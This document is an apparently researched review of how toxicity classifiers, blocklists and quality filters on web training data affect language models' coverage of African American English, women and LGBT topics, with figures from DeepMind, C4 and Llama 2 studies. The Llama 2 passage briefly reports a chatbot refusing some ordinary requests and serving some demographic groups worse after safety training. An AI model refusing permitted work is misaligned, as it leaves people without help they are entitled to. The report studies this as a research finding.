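| Filter at 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Filter at 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, 417 million parameters | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The strictest filter raised the model's overall loss by 0.29, which increased perplexity by about a third. The filtered model performed roughly as well as a model less than a third of its size, and clearly worse than that smaller model on LAMBADA.

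The strictest filter raised perplexity most on documents with high toxicity scores, as one would hope, multiplying it by about 2.5. But perplexity also rose by almost a fifth on documents that score below 0.1, which hardly anyone would call toxic.

The mildest filter seems to offer a much better trade-off. It raised loss on documents with high toxicity scores by 0.54, more than half of the strictest filter's 0.90, and cut the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.28. Overall loss rose by only 0.05, and LAMBADA accuracy dropped by less than two points.

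It's unclear how much of the general damage comes from removing toxic text and how much from having less text. The strictest filter left 78 million documents. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the model had begun to memorise this smaller collection, but it would still contain fewer facts and styles of writing. They didn't train a model on a random 22% of C4, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the smaller dataset alone.

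A model trained on little toxic text may also be worse at recognising it. When Welbl and colleagues trained PPLM's toxicity classifier on top of the most strictly filtered model, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73. They call the drop modest but warn that it could weaken methods in which a model checks its own output for toxicity.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on a much larger model called Gopher, argues for dealing with many harms after the main training run, partly because the same model may have to write politely in one role and spot abuse in another. The report adds that developers rarely repeat a training run because of the cost, so they are slow to fix mistakes in the training data.

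### Actresses, ethnic groups and dialects

Welbl and colleagues measured topic coverage using sentences from Wikipedia. About 3,200 describe male or female actors, and about 7,700 describe Americans of European, African, Asian or Hispanic descent. Encyclopedia sentences are rarely abusive, so a model that gets worse at predicting them has lost coverage of those topics without becoming safer.

The model trained without toxicity filtering predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but raised the loss for female actors more at every threshold. The gap appeared only after filtering, so it can't have carried over from the original web text.

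Among ethnic groups, the model initially predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans. Yet filtering raised loss the most for Hispanic Americans, followed by Asian Americans, African Americans and European Americans, so it did not simply widen existing gaps.

Welbl and colleagues attribute the uneven damage to bias in the toxicity classifier. This could explain the result for the Hispanic sentences if a large share of web pages that mention "Latina" are pornographic and Perspective therefore scores harmless pages with the same word too high. But the damage could also occur without any bias. A model may predict some sentences well because it has seen the same names and facts many times, and it would lose that advantage if most of the web pages were removed for any reason. The missing control, a model trained on a random 22%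 of C4, would also have helped to separate these explanations.

To measure dialect coverage, the researchers used tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues. The ordinary model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on White-aligned English, which correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118. Filtering raised the loss on both, and raised it more on AAE at every threshold.

Bias in the classifier is easier to demonstrate here. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. The average scores were 0.36 and 0.26, both far above the thresholds for the training data, so the filters probably removed a great deal of casual writing in both dialects. AAE text was scarcer to begin with, making up only 0.07% of C4's documents by a count that Welbl and colleagues cite.

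A bigger model wouldn't have solved this. *Scaling Language Models* reports perplexity on the same two kinds of tweets for models ranging from 44 million parameters up to Gopher. Perplexity fell for both dialects as the models grew, but at about the same rate, so it stayed higher for AAE.

### When most alarms are false

Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores became less accurate as their models became less toxic. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human toxicity ratings were fairly high for the ordinary model but fell towards zero as detoxification got stronger, while Perspective's average score stayed at about 0.85. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still flagged were harmless.

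The share of a classifier's flags that are correct can fall even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 80% of the toxic ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 toxic and 18 harmless continuations, so 82% of its flags are correct. If detoxification cuts the number of toxic continuations to 10 in 1,000, the same classifier flags 8 toxic and about 20 harmless ones, and only 29% of its flags are correct. A developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score from there is mostly removing harmless text.

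Perspective gave high toxicity scores to some harmless text. A model with the strictest training filter and the output filter wrote an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95, perhaps because "bass" contains a vulgar word. A description of a beer scored 0.90.

Other high-scoring texts were harmless mentions of identity groups. One that recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break" scored 0.80. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the ordinary model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained "gay". The equivalent share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% with the ordinary model to 11.7% with the strictest filter.

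The 30.2% figure shows that a developer who used Perspective to make this model even less toxic would push it away from the word "gay". It doesn't show that the filtered model already avoids gay people, and may even be evidence of the opposite. The share of high-scoring continuations containing "gay" rose more than sevenfold, so the number of such continuations can only have fallen if the total number of high-scoring continuations fell by an even larger factor. If all prompts of a kind carried the same risk, the probabilities in the first table would imply that the total fell only three- to fourfold. On that rough estimate, the strictest model wrote high-scoring text containing "gay" about twice as often as the ordinary model did.

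The evidence that these particular alarms were false is weaker than the evidence for false alarms in general. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. In the experiment that combined all three methods, the annotators had only three continuations with scores of at least 0.75 to rate, so the most extreme result is based on very little data.

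Perspective did not become less reliable in every respect. Across continuations of all scores, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the ordinary model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.17 when the researchers added the output filter. It returned to 0.49 when they also added PPLM.

Human ratings also have problems. The annotators agreed only moderately, and the researchers list many cases that the instructions left unclear, such as sarcasm, news reports about violence, and text that quotes an insult to object to it. About 62% of the annotators said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

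### Prompts in African American English

Welbl and colleagues also used the tweets as prompts and found that models wrote more toxic text in response to AAE, as measured by Perspective. The ordinary model's probability of toxicity was 0.72 for AAE prompts and 0.59 for White-aligned prompts. With the strictest training filter, these probabilities fell to 0.22 and 0.14, but the ratio between the dialects grew from 1.2 to 1.6.

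Human annotators saw no such gap. They rated 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, and the table shows the average share of ratings that were toxic, with standard errors.

| Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

Welbl and colleagues rightly take this as a warning against relying on automatic scores alone. Perspective's tendency to overrate the toxicity of AAE would explain the difference, but 100 continuations are too few to be sure.

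The probability of toxicity also magnifies small differences in the toxicity rate per continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to rates of 5.0% and 3.5%. The standard error of the difference between the two human ratings for the ordinary model is about 4.5 percentage points, so the annotators could easily have missed a gap of 1.5 points. Their ratings therefore don't show whether Perspective is wrong about AAE prompts.

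The annotators also had no information about dialect. Sap and colleagues had found that having this information makes people less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge the omission but point out that their annotators were rating machine-generated text.

### Why loss hardly registers an output filter

Welbl and colleagues estimated that the output filter, which chooses the best of four continuations, raised loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token, with little difference between the groups. This small increase doesn't show that the filter is harmless, because the bound they proved, described at the start of this reference, holds even for a grossly biased filter.

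Suppose the model alone produces a text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and the filter accepts it with probability *c*(*x*). The system keeps writing new texts until the filter accepts one. It therefore produces *x* with probability

*p*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of *c* over everything the model writes. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities of all texts add up to 1 again.

*Z* is an average of probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. The value of *c*(*x*) is at least *ε*, the lowest acceptance probability the filter gives to any text. The system must therefore produce *x* with a probability of at least *ε* × *p*(*x*).

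Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, gives

loss with filter ≤ loss without filter − (ln *ε*) / *n*

The logarithm of *ε* is negative, so the last term is an increase. In the earlier example, with a minimum acceptance rate of 1% and a text of 100 tokens, it was 4.6 / 100, or 0.046. If a filter accepted only one in 100 million texts on some topic, the limit would be 0.18 for a text of the same length. The strictest training filter raised loss across all of C4 by more than 0.18.

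A filter rejects a whole text at once, so the penalty to loss is spread over all its tokens. PPLM intervenes at each token, so its effect on loss can add up over the length of a text.

*Z*, the share of the model's text that the filter accepts, can hide even more. If a filter rejects a tenth of what the model writes, *Z* is 0.9, and each accepted text becomes about 11% more likely, which slightly lowers the loss on it. If most of a group's test sentences are of the kind the filter accepts, the group's average loss may barely change, even though the filter has removed all other text about the group.

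Choosing the best of four continuations doesn't reject any text outright. A text is chosen only if the other three continuations all score as more toxic. For a text that the classifier considers more toxic than 90% of the model's output, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The text could be any of the four continuations, so it becomes 250 times rarer. If it is 100 tokens long, this adds only 0.055 to the loss per token.

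Welbl and colleagues extend the warning to training filters. Training a second model on the filtered output of a model that reproduces the web perfectly amounts to training it on filtered web pages. If the second model learns perfectly, it will have the same small increase in loss as the filtered system and the same gaps in coverage.

This is an argument by analogy, and the bound doesn't apply to the experiment. A training filter removes documents permanently, so *ε* is zero and the bound is infinite. In practice, a model can predict removed documents fairly well from similar ones that remain. But the earlier warning about small gaps in loss still applies, so the gaps for actresses and Hispanic Americans may understate what the filtered models stopped writing about.

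### Is the trade-off necessary?

Welbl and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between low toxicity and good coverage is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if researchers can build less biased classifiers. They repeat the point in a summary for DeepMind's website.

Their data support the first half of this better than the second. Toxicity and coverage clearly don't fall in proportion to each other. The filter at 0.2 achieved a good part of the improvement with a small fraction of the general decline in performance. The output filter reduced toxicity more than any training filter without changing the model's grasp of any dialect, though it may still have kept the model from using that ability, for the reasons above. Many of the texts that Perspective flagged at the end were harmless, so removing them could not have made anyone safer.

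But the researchers didn't try a less biased classifier, so they have no direct evidence that one would help. At the strictest threshold, even a perfectly fair classifier might not help much, because for a small dialect the amount of text removed may matter as much as how fairly it is chosen. If 0.07% of C4 is in AAE, the full collection contains about 255,000 AAE documents. A filter that kept 22% of every dialect would leave about 56,000 of them, while mainstream English would still have tens of millions of documents.

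Developers have since drawn different conclusions. The team behind Falcon, a family of open language models, filtered adult pages by web address alone. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites the finding by Welbl and colleagues as one reason for not running a classifier on the text. The makers of the Dolma collection trained and used classifiers to detect hate and sexual content, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). *Apertus* (2025) reports a compromise for an open multilingual model, whose developers scored documents in nine languages and removed the most toxic 5% in each. That is a third of the share removed by the mildest filter in the DeepMind experiment, but a fixed 5% cut can still remove a larger share of some dialects within a language than of others.

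Newer classifiers still have this problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity on web documents, half of which contained vocabulary typical of AAE. Thirteen of the filters, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove the AAE documents. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of vulnerable groups.

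How much a group loses depends heavily on the filter, though, which gives some hope that better filters are possible. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on sentences from the web. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%, HateBERT 0.4%, and a list of sexual words 99.3%.

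Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences for that study and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The researchers had picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower, but a careful reader would evidently still keep much of what they remove. A more radical approach is to leave toxic text in the training data and deal with the model's behaviour later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a better trade-off from this approach.

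The C4 dataset that Welbl and colleagues used had already been filtered. Its makers had removed pages containing words from a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, including pages that used those words harmlessly. Even the "ordinary" model in the experiment was therefore trained on filtered web text, and all the drawbacks the study measured are in addition to the earlier loss of those harmless pages.

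## Word lists and quality filters applied to web text before training

Welbl and colleagues scored every document for toxicity before deciding what to remove, but developers of web datasets often use simpler filters. A blocklist removes every page that contains a forbidden word, while a quality filter keeps the pages that most resemble reference texts such as Wikipedia, books or news. Neither estimates toxicity, but both can remove much of the same writing that a biased toxicity classifier would.

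### A word list made for autocomplete

Google researchers built C4 from the April 2019 web crawl of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages. They discarded very short pages, placeholder text and anything that a language detector didn't classify as English with at least 99% probability. They also removed every page that contained even one word from a public blocklist, whatever the page was about.

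The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. Shutterstock uses it to filter autocomplete suggestions and recommendations, according to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The compilers asked "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admit that the answers are subjective and vary between cultures.

A photo library can sensibly leave "sex" out of its search suggestions and lose little, because customers can still type the whole word. A language model trained only on pages without the word has no such way around the filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's T5 model, whose vocabulary comes from the filtered text, has to split "sex" into "s" and "ex".

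### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues produced C4 both with and without the blocklist, so comparing the two versions shows which pages the list removed. The list cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million (7.6%), and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. The filter removes long pages more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

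To find out what the missing pages were about, the researchers randomly sampled 100,000 of them and had a program sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The 31% is only a rough estimate of the share that was pornography, since a health cluster can include some pornographic pages and a sexual one can include sex education.

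Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 identity terms and calculated each term's pointwise mutual information with removal. This is the logarithm of

removal rate of pages with the term / removal rate of all pages

The measure is zero if the term makes no difference and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if pages with the term are twice as likely to be removed. The highest values were for "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". The high value for "heterosexual" suggests that the list tends to remove any discussion of sexual orientation. That still affects gay people more, because an article about a straight couple's wedding rarely calls them heterosexual.

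The researchers then read some of the removed pages, apparently 50 mentioning "lesbian" and 50 mentioning "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, either figure could easily be 12 points too high or too low.

Stranisci and colleagues tested the same list on sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. It flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These figures don't measure how much of all text about either group the list would remove, because the sample excluded sentences that no filter had flagged. A different list, mainly of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones. It contains no slurs aimed at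 transgender people, so it would miss some abuse of them.

### Removal by dialect

Dodge and colleagues used the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues to assign each page to its most likely variety of English.

| Variety | Share of pages the blocklist removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
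| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The blocklist includes the variant of the n-word that ends in "a", which could explain much of the gap. Davidson and colleagues had found this word in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. A web page made up of 25 random tweets would have a 43% chance of containing the word if the tweets were black-aligned and a 4% chance if they were white-aligned. Web pages aren't strings of random tweets, so the close match to the measured figures is partly luck. But a filter that removes a page for a single use of a word can evidently remove nearly half of a community's pages, even if the word appears in only one message in 44.

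The 42% excludes AAE pages that C4's language detector had already removed, because those pages are missing from both versions. Blodgett and colleagues had found that such detectors reject AAE more often than mainstream English.

It's also unclear how many of these pages are really in AAE, because the dialect model was trained on tweets and may misclassify other kinds of text.

### What AAE speakers found in C4

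For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 pages from C4 that the dialect model had rated at least 50% likely to be in AAE. About three quarters of the pages came from the filtered version, and the blocklist had removed the rest. The speakers found features of AAE in fewer than half of the 1,054 pages.

| Model's estimated probability of AAE | Pages in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to speakers |
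|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The model was least accurate on the pages it classified most confidently. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble AAE tweets in vocabulary but contain no AAE grammar. Others were in different varieties, including Hawaiian Creole.

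The speakers' judgements, applied to the page counts in the table, imply that about 25,000 of these 60,000 pages contain AAE, or roughly one in 14,000 of all pages in C4. Some pages to which the model gave a lower probability may also contain AAE, but nobody checked them.

Even among the pages with AAE features in the filtered version, the speakers judged that 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these didn't seem to be by a human at all. The rest of the 51% included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and advertisements by companies imitating it, such as one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the pages that the model classified as AAE shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are a form of AAE that few people use with a chatbot. Some matches that short may be coincidence, but the researchers think they missed more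 lyrics than they wrongly counted.

The speakers also judged that 24.5% of the AAE in the filtered version reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to produce. These two figures are much weaker evidence because they mostly reflect individual speakers' opinions. The speakers agreed fairly well on whether a text was by a native speaker, with a score of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement), but the scores were only 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. On average, two speakers had only about 14 texts in common for these questions.

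The blocklist may have removed a large share of AAE even if these doubts about the dialect model are justified. The page counts in *Data Caricatures*, which differ slightly from those of Dodge and colleagues, imply that the list removed 37% of the pages the model classified as AAE. The speakers found AAE in a larger share of the removed pages than of the surviving ones. If that holds beyond their sample, the list removed more than 37% of the real AAE.

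Filtering also changed which kinds of AAE were left. A program that detects 17 grammatical features of the dialect found all of them less often after filtering, but some dropped more than others. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. Since some features are more typical of particular regions or social classes, the researchers suspect that filtering removes more of some AAE speakers' writing than of others'.

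### How quality filters work

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained a classifier to distinguish 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a second collection of 240 million words from random web pages. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the first collection. It adds up the weights for a page and converts the total to a probability that the page belongs with the first collection.

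The developers call this probability "quality", although nobody has labelled any page as good or bad. A toxicity classifier, by contrast, is trained on people's judgements of individual comments. A quality classifier may give a high score to a racist essay written like a newspaper column and a low score to a friendly post about someone's weekend.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the filter scores highly by running it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, all else being equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. The lower scores for these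 pronouns could disadvantage dialects that people mostly use in conversation.

The filter's scores did not track other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes. The sample of school newspapers was not representative because it included only schools that used one website template, and a postcode describes a school's area rather than the student who wrote the article. But an area's wealth has little to do with how abusive its school newspaper is, so the filter was selecting for something other than safety.

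### Ten filters and 10 million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied individual authors more directly. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page where the owners describe themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran ten filters on another page from each website. Six were quality filters, including a version of the one used for GPT-3, and four were language detectors.

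For most of the filters, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. A filter that treated all groups alike would remove about 10% of each group's pages. The GPT-3 filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. When the researchers instead kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of pages by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers remained. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations tended to score higher with every quality filter tested for this, but the relationship was weak. The researchers report no such test for one quality filter based on fixed rules. A page's topic often affected quality classifiers' scores more than where its author was from.

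Every filter removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The fixed rules from DeepMind's Gopher project, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Organisations more often publish product lists and other short, repetitive pages.

The language detectors had a clearer regional bias. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were partly in another language, but the detectors also mistook English text with many foreign names for another language. After the researchers accounted for topic and length, all four detectors still gave pages from Asia the lowest scores.

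*AboutMe* doesn't cover race or gender, because few website owners mention them and guessing would cause errors. It therefore can't show directly whether the filters remove more pages by Black or transgender authors. The researchers also tested each filter alone, while developers usually apply several in a row, so small differences multiply. If a blocklist keeps 58% of AAE pages and 94% of mainstream English pages, and a quality filter then keeps 10% of the remaining AAE pages and 20% of the remaining mainstream ones, only 6% of the original AAE pages are left, compared with 19% of the mainstream ones.

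### AAE in open training data

*Data Caricatures* counts AAE pages in 12 open collections of training text. The table shows seven of them, plus C4 without its blocklist. All the figures rely on the dialect model, so they probably overstate the amount of real AAE.

| Collection | Main method of selection | Share of AAE pages |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules and blocked web addresses | 0.12% |
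| Dolma | Rules and toxicity classifiers | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational content | 0.0009% |

(The page counts given for RedPajama-v2 work out at about 0.39%, so its figure is uncertain.)

Two comparisons suggest that quality filters reduce AAE's share of web text more than the blocklist does. AAE's share of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, is about 30 times lower than its share of FineWeb. DCLM-Baseline is a reconstruction of RefinedWeb without duplicates or pages that a quality classifier scored low. Its share of AAE is about 12 times lower than RefinedWeb's. The blocklist reduced AAE's share of C4 by about a third.

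These comparisons are an imperfect measure of how much AAE the quality filters removed. They use only samples of FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and removing duplicates also removes lyrics that many websites copy. The quality classifiers may also have discarded many lists of search terms that the dialect model mistakes for AAE, and removing those lists would not reduce the amount of real AAE.

The same problem affects the test from *Data Caricatures* mentioned earlier, in which 13 of 16 automated filters scored AAE pages lower than White-aligned ones. Two of the three exceptions are quality classifiers that use Wikipedia as a model of good text. This is surprising because, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, filters modelled on Wikipedia are likely to preserve mainly standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal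 style.

Subject matter may explain the exceptions. *AboutMe* found that a classifier trained on Wikipedia gives higher scores to pages about music and film, which Wikipedia covers extensively. Such a classifier might score pages full of rappers' names highly even if AAE grammar does not raise their scores.

The researchers chose pages that the dialect model rated as at least 80% likely to be in AAE. In C4, the speakers had found AAE features in less than a third of such pages. If the pages in this test were similar, most weren't in AAE, so the finding that 13 filters disfavour them is weaker evidence of dialect bias than it seems. The pages were also shorter on average than the White-aligned ones, and some quality filters penalise short pages.

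A second experiment used more authentic material: conversation transcripts, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters rated the transcripts higher than the other two sources, and 12 rated the tweets higher than the lyrics. The filters thus tend to keep the most natural AAE, but such transcripts are rare on the web. The experiment included no transcripts of mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally. Matched conversations in both dialects would answer that question much better than more web pages.

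### The case for filtering

Much of the text these filters remove is no loss. Nearly a third of the pages the blocklist removed from C4 were in largely sexual clusters. Among the pages Dodge and colleagues read, 78% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 64% of those mentioning "gay" were offensive or sexual. A model that learned the word "lesbian" mostly from pornography might associate it with sex even when a user asks about adoption law. Keeping all of this text could therefore harm the people whose harmless pages the list also removes.

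The blocklist also removed some text that AAE speakers would not want a model to imitate. The speakers who worked on *Data Caricatures* found more inappropriate and stereotyped text in C4 before filtering than after it, although they often disagreed about individual pages. Adding more AAE from the web would not help much if it came from advertisers and parodies. The paper also cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English. A model can answer that way and still understand AAE, but it needs AAE text to learn from. Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors may not want anyone to train a model on their pages.

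These reasons justify filtering, but not filtering by single words. A word list blocks a page of medical advice along with a pornographic page that uses the same word, and it misses abuse that avoids the listed words or disguises them with asterisks. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data for this reason.

Researchers disagree about how much strict quality filtering helps a model overall. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested looser versions of standard filters, including ones without the language detector or the rule that a page must contain common English words, and concluded that training is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models trained repeatedly on a small, carefully filtered collection did better than those trained once on a larger, less filtered one. The answer may depend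 on how much text and computing power a developer has. If looser filters do little harm to performance, developers could keep some African American English in the training data without having to identify it first.

### What developers report

Developers usually judge a filter by how well the resulting models do on standard benchmarks. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, takes this approach. It filters text with a language detector and a quality classifier set to a very low threshold, then compares the benchmark scores of otherwise identical models trained on this collection and on others. A low threshold should keep more of the unusual writing than a strict one, but average benchmark scores can't confirm this.

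*Data Caricatures* points out that common benchmarks draw on sources such as video captions and academic exams, which are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter that removed every AAE page might not lower a model's scores at all. Figures for particular groups tend to come from separate audits, sometimes by people who also build the datasets. Li Lucy, Luca Soldaini and Jesse Dodge, for example, worked on both *AboutMe* and Dolma. Developers could run similar audits before they train a model, when they can still change a filter without having to retrain.

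Outsiders can't check any of this for closed frontier models, because the developers don't release their training data and describe their filters vaguely or not at all. The closest substitutes are open collections that try to reproduce commercial ones, including several of the 12 in *Data Caricatures*. But a company might filter more strictly than the builders of these collections did, or it might license interviews and hire AAE speakers to write new text. Outsiders can test how well a model handles AAE, but they can't trace a failure to a particular filter.

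## Keeping toxic text in training and removing toxic behaviour afterwards

To avoid the losses that filters cause, developers can leave toxic text in the training data and then use further training or steering to discourage the model from producing abuse. Meta took this approach with Llama 2, a family of open language models released in July 2023, partly to avoid erasing demographic groups from the data. Later experiments suggest that toxic training text can make a model easier to detoxify, but they didn't test African American English (AAE).

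### Llama 2 and "demographic erasure"

Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives several reasons for not filtering the training text further. A model trained on hate speech should be better at classifying it, and should need fewer examples in safety training. Meta also wanted to avoid the "accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing".

It's unclear how much Meta's training data had been filtered. *Dolma* (2024) reviewed Meta's disclosures and concluded that Meta had apparently not filtered for toxicity, but found no list of sources and no account of any quality filter. If Meta drew on collections like C4, whose blocklist had already removed many AAE pages, some AAE text was lost before Meta decided whether to filter.

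Meta counted identity terms in Llama 2's training data. Its figures imply that "gay" appeared in about 1% of documents and "transgender" in about 0.25%. These counts include insults and pornography, and they don't measure how many mentions a filter would have removed. Meta didn't compare Llama 2 with a version trained on filtered text, and it didn't test dialects. Keeping toxic text was a reasonable precaution given the work by Xu, Welbl and their colleagues, but Meta's report has no evidence that it preserved the model's coverage of any group or dialect.

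The evidence on toxicity is also limited. Meta scored Llama 2's training documents with a version of HateBERT, and 0.2% received a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. But it scored each line separately and averaged the results, so a long page with a few vicious lines would score low. Before safety training, the four sizes of Llama 2 produced toxic text in 21% to 26% of cases on ToxiGen, a test built from machine-written statements about minority groups, compared with 22% to 23% for Llama 1. Meta suspects that Llama 2 did no better than other models because its training data was only lightly filtered. It also reports that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples for safety training, but gives no figures.

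Meta began Llama 2's safety training with a few thousand example answers written by annotators, then switched to reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on people's judgements of which answers were safest. Adding more safety data left the average helpfulness score unchanged, and the chatbot wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. These overall figures could hide worse service for a small group. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) reports that, on harmless prompts, Llama 2's chat models showed a sharper trade-off between safety and helpfulness for some demographic groups. Keeping groups represented in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished chatbot will serve them equally well.

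Other open developers, including the makers of Dolma, have kept some filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent model whose developers removed sexual and other unsuitable content before training and added separate safety training afterwards. *Toxicity of the Commons* proposes a compromise for public-domain text, which is too scarce to discard freely. It keeps the vast majority of the data and uses toxic passages to generate synthetic text. Rewriting passages might preserve more topics than deleting them, but it could also turn dialect into mainstream English, as GPT-3 did when Zhou and colleagues used it to relabel tweets.

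### Recognising and producing abuse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how toxicity filters affect a model's ability to recognise abuse. They started from a copy of C4 to which the blocklist had not been applied, filtered it in different ways, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the resulting versions. One filter worked in reverse, removing the text with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores.

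The researchers tested how well each model recognised abuse by training it further on labelled examples and calculating its AUC on new ones. They tested how toxic the models' output was by having them continue toxic prompts, harmless prompts and prompts about gender, race and religion, then scoring the continuations with Perspective. The table gives average percentage changes from the model trained on all the text.

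| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pages with blocklisted words | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

(These thresholds aren't comparable with those in the DeepMind experiment, where far fewer documents scored above 0.5.)

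Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing toxic output and recognising toxicity, but filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by a third and recognition by less than 2%. Even that small loss may be partly noise, because the researchers trained each model only once, and the paper lists two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The loss at 0.3 is more convincing. It comes mostly from two sets of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. On one of them, the AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 (out of 100).

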